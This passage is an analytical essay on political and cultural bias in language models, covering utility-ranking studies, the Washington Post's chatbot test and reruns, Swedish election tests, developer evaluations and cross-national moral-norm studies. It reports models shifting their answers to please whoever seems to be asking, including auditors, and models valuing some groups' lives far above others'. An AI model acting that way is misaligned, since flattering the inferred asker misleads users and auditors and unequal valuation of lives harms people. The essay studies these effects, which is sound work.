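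*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests what happens when GPT-4o is allowed to treat lives equally. The researchers compared all pairs of 11 countries from the original experiment, in both directions and three times each. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

This doesn't quite refute the original result. Mazeika and colleagues had already written that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright, and a developer could easily have trained it to call all lives equal. A model with no preference should also split its forced choices evenly across both orders of the options, and GPT-4o did not. Its choices are evidently consistent in some way, but they may reflect only a tie-breaker, like that of a person who thinks two candidates equally good and always picks the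 younger one if made to choose. This explanation is harder to apply to a choice between ten Americans and one Japanese person, which isn't a tie, and a scale that compares countries without giving numbers of people doesn't test that case.

GPT-4o probably had a mild tendency to favour some nationalities in forced choices, which the ratio of ten to one greatly exaggerates. Even a ratio of 1.7 would not be even-handed. It is much less clear that the tendency is political. Most American liberals would say that a Nigerian and an American life are worth the same. Mazeika and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so nobody can say whether liberals forced to choose would favour the same countries.

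### Race, immigration and political labels

Later tests used categories closer to American politics. In October and November 2025, the writer Arctotherium applied the exchange-rate method to newer models. Arctotherium (2025) reported in *New Data Reveals Political Bias in LLMs* that most of them valued white people, men and officers of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, less than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at one eighth of a Black life and one eighteenth of a South Asian one. GPT-5 valued other races almost equally but white lives at about one twentieth as much. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating everyone equally. Arctotherium also tested political affiliation and found that most models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists, and that Claude strongly favoured communists.

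These results are better evidence of a left lean than the ranking of countries, because several unrelated categories point the same way and models from different companies broadly agree. But the ratios come from the same kind of calculation, so a low value of a would inflate them in the same way. Among the exceptions, DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans more than four times as highly as skilled immigrants.

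The immigration results also suggest that models respond to the words as much as to the people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" at the top and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, just above ICE agents. Both phrases describe people in a country without permission, so the model can't have been ranking the value of their lives in any ordinary sense. It may have learned that one phrase appears in sympathetic writing and the other in hostile writing. That is arguably a political bias, since American conservatives use "illegal alien" more often, but it's a bias about language. "Capitalist" has a similar problem, because it can mean someone who supports free markets or someone who owns a factory. A fairer test would use several names for each group, including neutral ones, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

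The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, now compares newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in its *AI Values Dashboard*. Each model sees every pair in both orders and gives a brief reason before it chooses. If its choice changes with the order, the published data mark the pair as a tie. The questions about countries ask which country the model trusts more to be a force for good and whose growing influence it would welcome. Someone can trust Norway more than North Korea and still think a Norwegian's life is worth no more than a North Korean's, so these rankings can't confirm or refute the earlier results about how models value lives.

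### Whether the preferences affect a model's work

A ranking matters more if it changes what a model does for users. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced choices with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the others, so the choices were again highly consistent.

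The preferences look modest in the published examples. In DeepSeek V3.2's ranking by religion, the three best outcomes all saved 1,000 people and the three worst all saved one. Saving 1,000 Christians instead of one raised the utility by 5.06, while saving one Christian instead of one Hindu raised it by only 0.30. The slope of the logarithmic curve, a, is therefore 5.06 / ln(1,000) = 0.73, and saving one Christian has the same utility as saving e^(0.30/0.73), or about 1.5, Hindus. This is only one pair of religions in one model, and other pairs may differ more. The rankings of policies were more plainly political. DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini all put a nationwide abortion ban at or near the bottom, and DeepSeek and Kimi put a $2 trillion Green New Deal at the top.

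Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for imaginary competitions. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low. Three other models judged their quality without knowing about the prize. The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so there was no clear sign that the models tried harder for the groups or policies they preferred.

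The tasks could detect a difference in effort. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its work won 76.8% of the time. When the prize would fund something harmful, its work won only 40.5% of the time against work done with no prize. So what the prize would fund did affect the models' work, at least when it was plainly bad.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates it in other settings. This is persuasive about how much effort a model makes, but most people who worry about these rankings worry about its decisions. A model that writes equally good essays for every cause might still favour one patient over another when a hospital asks it to order a waiting list. The most direct test would give models realistic patient records that differ only in nationality, religion or politics, and allow them to rank two patients equally.

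## Whether tests on political questions show the same leaning

Moral questionnaires leave a model's politics unclear, partly because researchers have to infer a political position from answers about loyalty and disgust. Asking about taxes or the death penalty avoids that step. Most of these political tests find that models lean left, at least by American standards, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the wording of the task and on the comparison group.

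### The Washington Post's test

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), published by the Washington Post in June 2026, tested six models. The 30 questions came from academic researchers and covered topics such as the electoral college, campaign spending and taxes on the wealthy. The models were told to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked every question five times and found that the share of answers in each category stayed about the same.

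The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning positions:

| Model | Left-only answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Each question is worth 3.3 points, so Claude and Grok differ by one question. GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers, five that presented both sides and one right-only answer. It endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude.

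Thirty words leave room for about two sentences, which can explain why many answers gave only one side. The limit doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 picked the left 24 times and the right once, since a model with no lean that had to pick a side would presumably pick each about equally often.

### The same questions without the word limit

A critic of the Post's test reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, changing one feature after another. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

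| Version of the test | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | about 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9.3% |
| No fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the word limit and the rest of the system prompt deals with response bias, because those instructions made the models more likely to give one-sided answers on any topic. The critic suspected that the word "essay" was responsible, since essays often argue for one side. Rewording the instruction without "essay" seemed to reduce the effect, but the difference was within the margin of error.

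Dropping the fringe questions deals with item bias. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One excluded question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so a model's "no" isn't evidence of partisan lean. The filter keeps questions on which people disagree, which makes sense for a test of partisan lean, whereas ETHICS removed such questions.

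For GPT-5.5, changing the form removed 46 points and changing the questions removed another 18. The split might have been different if the fringe questions had been dropped first, because the effects can overlap.

Judging by the percentages, each model gave 150 answers without a system prompt (30 questions, five times each), and 95 of them, on 19 questions, remained after filtering. GPT-5.5's left-only answers therefore fell from 51 to 15, so 36 of its 55 answers to the excluded questions (65%) were left-only. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to excluded questions.

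However, nineteen questions is a small sample. GPT-5.5's 15 remaining left-only answers could come from just three questions that it answered the same way every time. A model that gave one-sided answers to a tenth of all political questions would still have a 13.5% chance of giving none on 19 of them, so Claude's zero does not prove that it never gives them.

### Presenting both sides and choosing one

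A model could set out the case for and against a wealth tax in every conversation and always end by recommending the tax. The Post's coding would count all of those answers as balanced, though it would be strange to call the model neutral.

The critic therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the 95 answers more strictly. Although 81.1% of GPT-5.5's answers included arguments from both sides, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left-leaning ones. On a further rubric that covered evidence, framing and final recommendation, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. The judges rated 81.1% of Claude's answers even-handed and 15.8% centre-left. So GPT-5.5 did lean left, but the Post exaggerated how one-sided it was.

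Forcing a model to choose makes its preference look much stronger. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by the research studio Convovo, first reported by TechCrunch. Convovo asked each model whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told it to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%. GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 races in heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 races in heavily Democratic ones.

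A slight preference could produce figures like these if it always broke ties the same way, so 97% doesn't show a stronger lean than the 67.4% above. The models could also search the web, and Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers, so some of the difference may come from what each model found. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Still, a voter could plausibly insist on a name, and the two models would give that voter opposite recommendations.

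### Where model graders put the centre

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the critic's graders, agreed with the Post's own labels on 178 of 180 answers. That is reassuring for labels such as "left only", but deciding whether a balanced answer is slightly left of centre takes finer judgement. Both graders also come from the same two companies as the models they graded.

*PoliticsBench*, the role-play test with three judge models, shows how much the graders can affect the results. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), Khetan and Khetan report averages between 24.8 and 38.6 for seven of the eight models. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, not significantly different from zero. The models committed more strongly to a stance in the scenarios than when asked directly (4.47 versus 3.08 on a five-point scale), but their political leanings hardly changed as the pressure grew.

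Khetan and Khetan also gave the judges three control answers. The left-leaning one scored +50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3 and the balanced one +15.5. Measured from the balanced answer, Claude's average of 24.8 is only about 9 points to the left and GPT's 29.1 about 14 points, less than half of their raw scores. But the midpoint between the two partisan answers is −6.1, and measured from there both models look further left than their raw scores suggest. With only one control answer of each kind, it is hard to know which score to treat as neutral.

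The choice of traits may explain the odd score for balance. The ten traits include moral certainty and "nuanced pragmatism". If moral certainty counts as conservative and nuance as liberal, as their pairing suggests, then an assistant gains liberal points by weighing both sides. Grok scored 17.9 out of 20 for moral certainty, and Claude scored 10.0.

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles and only 2.0% of far-right ones. Used as graders, such models would overstate a left lean in balanced answers and would be nearly useless for identifying extreme ones.

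### Americans of both parties as judges

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people grade the answers instead. They put the questions that the Post later borrowed to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 comparisons by 10,007 people. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models from all eight companies, and Democrats in those from seven.

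The strongest part of this result is that Democrats saw the slant too, though they had little reason to complain of answers that favoured their own side. If only Republicans had seen it, their suspicion of technology companies might have been the cause. People preferred neutral answers even to those that matched their party, and instructing the models to be neutral reduced the slant people saw.

Schaul reports that the study used the same system prompt as the Post with a longer word limit, so the instruction about an essay may have made these answers more one-sided too. The companies also ranked differently in the two tests. People in the study saw the models from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most slanted to the left, and DeepSeek's on average as indistinguishable from neutral. In the Post's test a year later, DeepSeek had the second-highest share of left-only answers, while xAI's Grok was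 below the middle. The models had changed in the meantime, and the Post counted positions rather than asking readers how slanted the answers seemed.

Perceived slant is close to Stray's standard of equal approval and has the same weakness when facts are in dispute. Hall acknowledges that people may see an accurate answer as slanted and a false one as neutral.

### Six models before the Swedish election

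All of these tests used American questions or American judges. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues tested six models in Swedish in the summer of 2026 for *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026). They took 97 policy proposals, such as a meat tax or Swedish membership of the euro, from the voting guides of Swedish news organisations and added ten of their own. They combined the proposals with 77 writing tasks, from speeches to social media posts, in neutral, positive and negative versions, which produced 148,302 requests.

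Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how far each text supported the proposal, from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against). Each model's position was its average rating on the neutral versions. The table gives the average distance from four of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, with the furthest left first.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
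|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six chatbots were nearest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was almost as near to the centre-right Moderates. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says that the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics and can't be said to support any party.

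That is a fair description of the averages, but the distances are a crude measure. The parties' positions are always −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote balanced text on every issue would score 0 on each, and its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's answers, between 1 and 2. A party that often chose the milder options (−1 or +1) would therefore look close to any cautious model. All the distances in the table are between 1 and 2, so the models' nearness to the Social Democrats could partly reflect how mildly the party answers.

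The models' texts also tended to support whatever was proposed. No model mostly opposed any proposal on the neutral versions, perhaps because of how the tasks were worded. One neutral version, for example, asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. This response bias was large enough that the models other than Grok scored about the same on a progressive proposal about gender (+0.83 for introducing a third legal gender) and a conservative one (+0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act). Grok scored −0.46 on the first and +1.92 on the second.

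The method for statements worded in opposite directions can separate a model's tendency to support any proposal from its position:

other models: tendency (0.83 + 0.79)/2 = 0.81, position (0.83 − 0.79)/2 = +0.02

Grok: tendency (−0.46 + 1.92)/2 = 0.73, position (−0.46 − 1.92)/2 = −1.19

Positive values indicate progressive positions. On this rough calculation, which is not in the paper, all the models were nearly equally inclined to support proposals. On gender, Grok was clearly conservative, while the others had no net position. A habit of agreeing can't explain why Grok opposed one proposal and supported the other, though the two aren't exact opposites, since someone could defend the existing law and still reject a third gender. Grok was also more supportive than the other models of life sentences for teenagers and of making teachers and health workers report undocumented migrants.

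Human coders have not yet finished checking Gemini's ratings. The averages may also hide strong views that cancel out. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* compares 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and finds that the models' small overall lean is the net result of extreme views on particular topics.

### Left in Washington and central in Stockholm

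Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar test in the United States placed every model nearer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The same answers can put a model on the left in one country and in the center in another. Suppose positions on public welfare are scored from 0 for very little to 10 for a great deal, and the main American parties score 2 and 6 while the main Swedish parties score 5 and 9. A model that scores 7 is to the left of both American parties but halfway between the Swedish ones.

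The questions change from country to country, as well as the parties. American tests include single-payer health care because it divides Americans, and a model that supports it is scored as left-leaning. Swedish voting guides leave out the principle of publicly funded care, because Swedish parties broadly accept it, and instead cover matters such as profits from independent schools. A model can therefore lean left on an American test but not on a Swedish one, because the Swedish test omits the questions on which it leaned left.

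The two studies don't prove that this is what happened, because they used different models, issues and languages. A better test would compare the same set of answers with the positions of parties in both countries, using only proposals on which every party has a stated position. Still, "left-leaning" in most published results means left of the American centre, which may not be left of the centre in other countries.

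### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compares how well the model helps with each. Fortune (2025) lists the even-handedness scores that Anthropic published in November 2025: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic has continued to report on political bias in system cards for newer models, including one from June 2026.

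Small gaps between those scores mean little. *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* reports that the company cautioned that it had not tested all the models under identical settings. The grader also affects the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

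Paired requests test whether a model will argue for either side when told to, and today's models mostly will. In the Swedish study, models followed instructions to support a proposal 83–93% of the time and instructions to oppose one 97–99% of the time. But a model can argue well for both parties and still always recommend the same one when a user asks for advice. Grok 4's score of 96% would therefore be compatible with Grok 4.7's preference for Republicans even if both results came from the same version.

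OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* comes closer to testing what a model does unprompted. It uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from emotionally conservative to emotionally liberal. Graders check the responses for five faults, including personal opinions, lopsided coverage and language that escalates the user's own. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. The Decoder notes that strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones.

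In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had reduced bias by 30% and that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of bias. The second figure covers all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, the rate among political responses could be as high as 1%. That is still low, and hard to reconcile with the finding that two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre. The two results come from different models, but they also rely on different definitions of bias. An answer can weigh both sides and avoid personal opinions, yet still lean slightly towards one side.

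Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, points out that OpenAI did not say who wrote the test prompts. A company that designs its own test chooses what counts as a fault and can train its models on the behaviour it later measures. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude to describe opposing views fairly and scores it on doing so. This may well produce better answers, but it also means that independent tests are more informative about biases the developer didn't think of.

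### Where the remaining lean comes from

Models from different companies answer the same questions very differently. With the same 30-word limit, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 80% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7% of the time. The leading companies all pre-train on web text that probably overlaps a good deal, so most of that gap must come from post-training and standing instructions. This is good evidence that developers can reduce a lean if they try, but it doesn't explain why the remaining lean is usually to the left.

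Pre-training text is the obvious suspect for a shared lean. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, tested it without asking models for opinions. They measured how well ten models predicted real texts by political parties, using perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P)

P is the probability that the model gives the whole text, and L is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight possible next tokens. Lerner and Yvon then ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, giving 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst. A model with no leaning would average 2 for each family. Across the ten models, social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3, conservatives 2.4 to 3.1, liberals and the further left 1.5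 to 2.2, and nationalists 0.4 to 0.8.

The scores barely differed between base models and their post-trained versions, which supports the view that this pattern comes from pre-training. But the pattern favors large established parties more than the left, since conservatives came second and the further left did no better than liberals. Predicting a text well is also different from agreeing with it. A model may predict nationalist speeches less well because of their style, or because its training data contained fewer of them.

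Training for truthfulness may contribute to the leaning, as Fulay and colleagues found in their reward models, and deference to experts would add to it on climate change or vaccines. Together they can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support, and no evidence settles whether a murderer deserves to die.

Post-training models to be harmless and agreeable may also contribute to the leaning. Developers train models not to produce racist text, and if such text often appears near ordinary conservative opinions on the web, this training could make models avoid both. This would fit the OpinionQA result, in which OpenAI's post-trained model had moved further from conservatives than from liberals. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A developer could test it by training two copies of a base model,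 one with the anti-bigotry examples and one without, and comparing their answers on taxes and gun control.

Models may also be giving the answers they infer the tester wants, which would help explain the results in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. Six models answered 500 survey questions that divide the American parties. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time by default, but only 14–43% of the time when the asker was a conservative Republican. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time by default, and most described the likely asker as a researcher or pollster.

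This is strong evidence that a model's apparent politics depend on who seems to be asking, but weaker evidence about the cause of the default lean, because a model that simply favoured the Democratic answer might also infer that a reasonable asker would want to hear it. The progressive introduction still moved the models, to 85–93%, so they were not already answering as though the asker were certainly a Democrat.

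Staff politics are a popular explanation too, since most of the big laboratories are in the San Francisco area. Grok shows that a company's intentions can change a model's politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots had changed little as power shifted in Washington, with Grok the one notable exception. But companies don't always get the politics they intend. Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles", yet in the Post's test Arya gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

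## Cultural bias in a model's own values and in what it knows of other people's

Researchers use "cultural bias" for at least three faults. A model's default answers, given when nobody names a country, may resemble the values of some populations more than others. The model may be wrong about what people in other countries believe. Or it may fail to adapt its answers when someone asks in another language. Papers often report these as one fault, but a model can have any of them without the others.

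Suppose someone asks a model in English whether it is wrong to put a parent in a care home, and it says no. It correctly tells a sociologist that nearly all Georgians believe adult children have a duty to provide long-term care. But when a Georgian asks the original question in Georgian, it still says no, which many of her neighbours would find strange advice. Another model could switch its answer to "yes" in Georgian and still wrongly tell the sociologist that Georgians see no such duty.

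### Guessing the average person in 48 countries

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, tested what models know about other people's morals. They had answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries to the newer moral foundations questionnaire, which scores care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity from 1 to 5. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer the same items, and repeated each question ten times, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. They also tested Llama models and Gemini Pro, and all the models they tested are now old.

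For each country, the researchers calculated the distance between the model's estimates and people's actual averages:

distance = √(sum over the six foundations of (model − people)²)

A model has a distance of about 1.2 (0.5 × √6) if it is half a point too low on all six foundations, or if it is 1.2 points off on purity and exactly right on the other five. The distance was greatest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

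The models also erred in a consistent direction, overestimating how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia cared about morality overall and underestimating it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Zewail says in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that the models portray less Western nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". Care and authority were among the values they overestimated in Western countries. The result for authority is surprising, because a model that had simply absorbed the usual contrast between an individualist West and a deferential East would underestimate it there. The pattern looks more like a general tendency to rate familiar countries favorably.

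English prompts are not the main cause. The researchers used translated questionnaires to collect new data from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, and prompted the models in the same languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated non-Western scores. The pattern also appeared in data from 63 countries based on a different theory of morality, which has seven parts such as family loyalty, reciprocity and bravery.

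One of the researchers, Mohammad Atari, told Dolan that models may estimate values more accurately for countries with a free press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. This makes sense if models learn about a country from what people publish there, since censored text is a poor guide to private opinion. But countries with a free press also tend to be rich and well represented on the web, so comparing them with other countries can't show which of these factors matters.

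Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used the same questionnaire with six open-weight models and 19 cultural groups. This time the models matched Japanese answers worst, while some came close to the answers of South Africans and Nigerians. The published distances are hard to interpret, since one is 4.3 points although the scale's ends are only four points apart, but the rankings suggest that which countries a model gets wrong depends partly on the model.

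Münker also checked whether naming a culture changed the answers. It made a statistically significant difference on only 2 of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, but on 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Some models' answers therefore barely depended on the country, while others' changed with it, though not always accurately.

### How a correlation of 0.90 can ignore the country

Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025), in *EvalMORAAL*, report a result that seems far better. They compared 20 models with the World Values Survey, in which people around the world rate how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to +1. For each of 55 countries and 19 topics, such as divorce, tax cheating and the death penalty, they asked each model to recall the country's norms, reason about them briefly and give a score. Claude 3 Opus's scores correlated with the survey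 at 0.90, and GPT-4o's at 0.89.

Each correlation pools all 1,045 combinations of country and topic. A model can do well on such a measure by knowing that people everywhere dislike theft more than divorce, as a small example shows:

| | People's average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, country 1 | −0.9 | −0.85 |
| Theft, country 2 | −0.8 | −0.85 |
| Divorce, country 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Divorce, country 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

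The correlation between the two columns is 0.97, although the model gives the same answers for both countries. Its answers therefore show nothing about how the two countries differ.

The obvious remedy is to calculate a separate correlation across countries for each topic. Mohammadi and colleagues instead report the average size of the error for each topic, which for the three best models was 0.31 on homosexuality and 0.22 on divorce. An error of 0.31 is about 1.4 points on the survey's original ten-point scale.

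It is still unlikely that the best models ignored country altogether. If a model gave every country the correct world average for each topic, its correlation with the survey would be

r = √(B / (B + W))

where B is the variance between the topic averages and W is the average variance between countries on the same topic. To reach 0.90, B would have to be about 4.3 times W. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, give W as 0.075 for the same survey and the overall average as −0.576, so B would have to be about 0.32. With an average that low and a floor of −1, this would take something like a third of the topics averaging +0.18 worldwide and every other topic at exactly −1. Real opinion is nowhere near that tidy. On this rough calculation, which is in neither paper, the best models must have known a fair amount about how countries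 differ.

Zewail and colleagues can also be right, because their distance measure counts errors that push every score up or down, while correlation ignores them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) gives an example. Two OpenAI models, the newer of them GPT-4o, predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

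The two studies also cover different topics. Journalists and pollsters write about whether Nigerians accept divorce, and the World Values Survey publishes its results, which may have been in the models' training data. Far fewer people write about how well the average Nigerian would say a statement about purity describes them. A model could reproduce the published facts about a country and still be bad at guessing answers to questions its training data didn't cover.

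### The gap between the West and elsewhere

*EvalMORAAL* also reports that the correlation, averaged over the models, was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest of the world. Ramezani and Xu's *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) had similarly found that models trained on English text were more accurate about moral norms in rich Western countries than elsewhere.

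Some of the gap may be arithmetic, though. If a model's errors are unrelated to the true scores, then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true scores and e is the spread of the errors. Western publics mostly accept divorce and condemn theft, so their scores are far apart. A country that condemns both has scores bunched near −1, and the same size of error does more damage to the correlation there. Correlations of 0.82 and 0.61 would come from equally large errors if Western scores were about 1.9 times as spread out as the others. That may be more than the real difference in spread, and average errors for each region would settle the matter. The distances in Zewail and colleagues' study don't have this weakness and are also worst outside the West, so there probably is a real gap in knowledge, but 0.82 against 0.61 may exaggerate it.

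The three best models also showed an odd pattern by topic, with their largest average error, 0.41, on political violence. People in nearly every country condemn political violence, so mixing up countries can't explain much of that error. More likely, the models were wrong about how strongly people in general condemn it, which would reflect poor knowledge of people but little cultural bias.

### Whose values the default answers resemble

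Tests of a model's default values ask questions without naming a country. In the best-known early result, *Which Humans?* (Atari and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT's answers were most like those of people in WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and less like those of people in culturally more distant countries. Two other studies, both cited in the literature review of *EvalMORAAL*, had similar results. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT aligned strongly with American norms, and Tao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT models leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. These studies tested models that few people still use.

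Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, repeated this kind of test in dozens of languages, though again with an old model, GPT-4o mini. They asked the model 13 questions worded identically in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, using the languages in which the surveys were conducted in each country, ten times per language. The prompts didn't name the country or ask what people there think. The model's answers fitted English-speaking and Western European countries best. For other countries, the answers correlated less well with public opinion and were also further from it in absolute terms, so a narrow spread of scores can't fully explain the poorer fit.

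The resemblance depends on the subject. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers in all languages stayed close to the range of Western opinion. The paper also reports that Western publics accept these things more than others do, so the model should be more permissive than people in non-Western countries. In one place, however, the paper contradicts this by calling the model more restrictive than they are.

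GPT-4o mini was stricter than people almost everywhere, including the West, about cheating on taxes, dodging fares, taking bribes and claiming benefits without entitlement. It condemned these acts almost without exception in every language. Its profile therefore looks more like that of a company's assistant, which avoids judging users' private lives and doesn't excuse fraud, than that of a typical Swede or American. Post-training could produce such a profile without anyone intending to favour the West, and it would still be closest to the profiles of countries where people are tolerant about sex and divorce.

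Some population's values will always be the closest to a model's defaults, so we learn little just from finding that Sweden's are. How far the defaults are from each population's values matters more. If a model is 0.3 points from Sweden and 0.4 from Nigeria on a ten-point scale, hardly any user will notice the difference, but if it is 4 points from Nigeria, many Nigerians will.

### The same question in another language

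People often hope that a model that learns a language will also pick up its speakers' values. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this, as models aligned more closely with a culture when prompted in its main language. Later studies confirm that the language changes the answers, but provide much weaker evidence that the changes match what speakers believe.

In Vicario and colleagues' study, the model's answers varied a good deal between languages, but languages with similar answers did not form recognisable families. Differences between Western and other countries were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. The researchers describe this as convergence towards a common moral centre.

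Some of that convergence must come from how the study calculated its country scores. Each country's score is an average of the model's answers in its survey languages, weighted by the share of questionnaires in each language. In Kenya, 86% of the questionnaires were in English, so the model's English answers make up 86% of Kenya's score, and Kenya comes out close to Britain whatever the model knows about Kenyans. Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia all get the same score because all their questionnaires were in Arabic. The study is therefore better evidence about what users in those countries would see than about whether the model can tell the countries apart.

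*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 14 topics in 16 languages. In each language, each model wrote ten passages arguing for a position on each topic, ten arguing against it and ten on the topic in general. The researchers converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a small classifier to separate the "for" passages from the "against" passages. They then used the classifier to place the general passages between the two. The average position of the general passages is the model's neutral point in that language.

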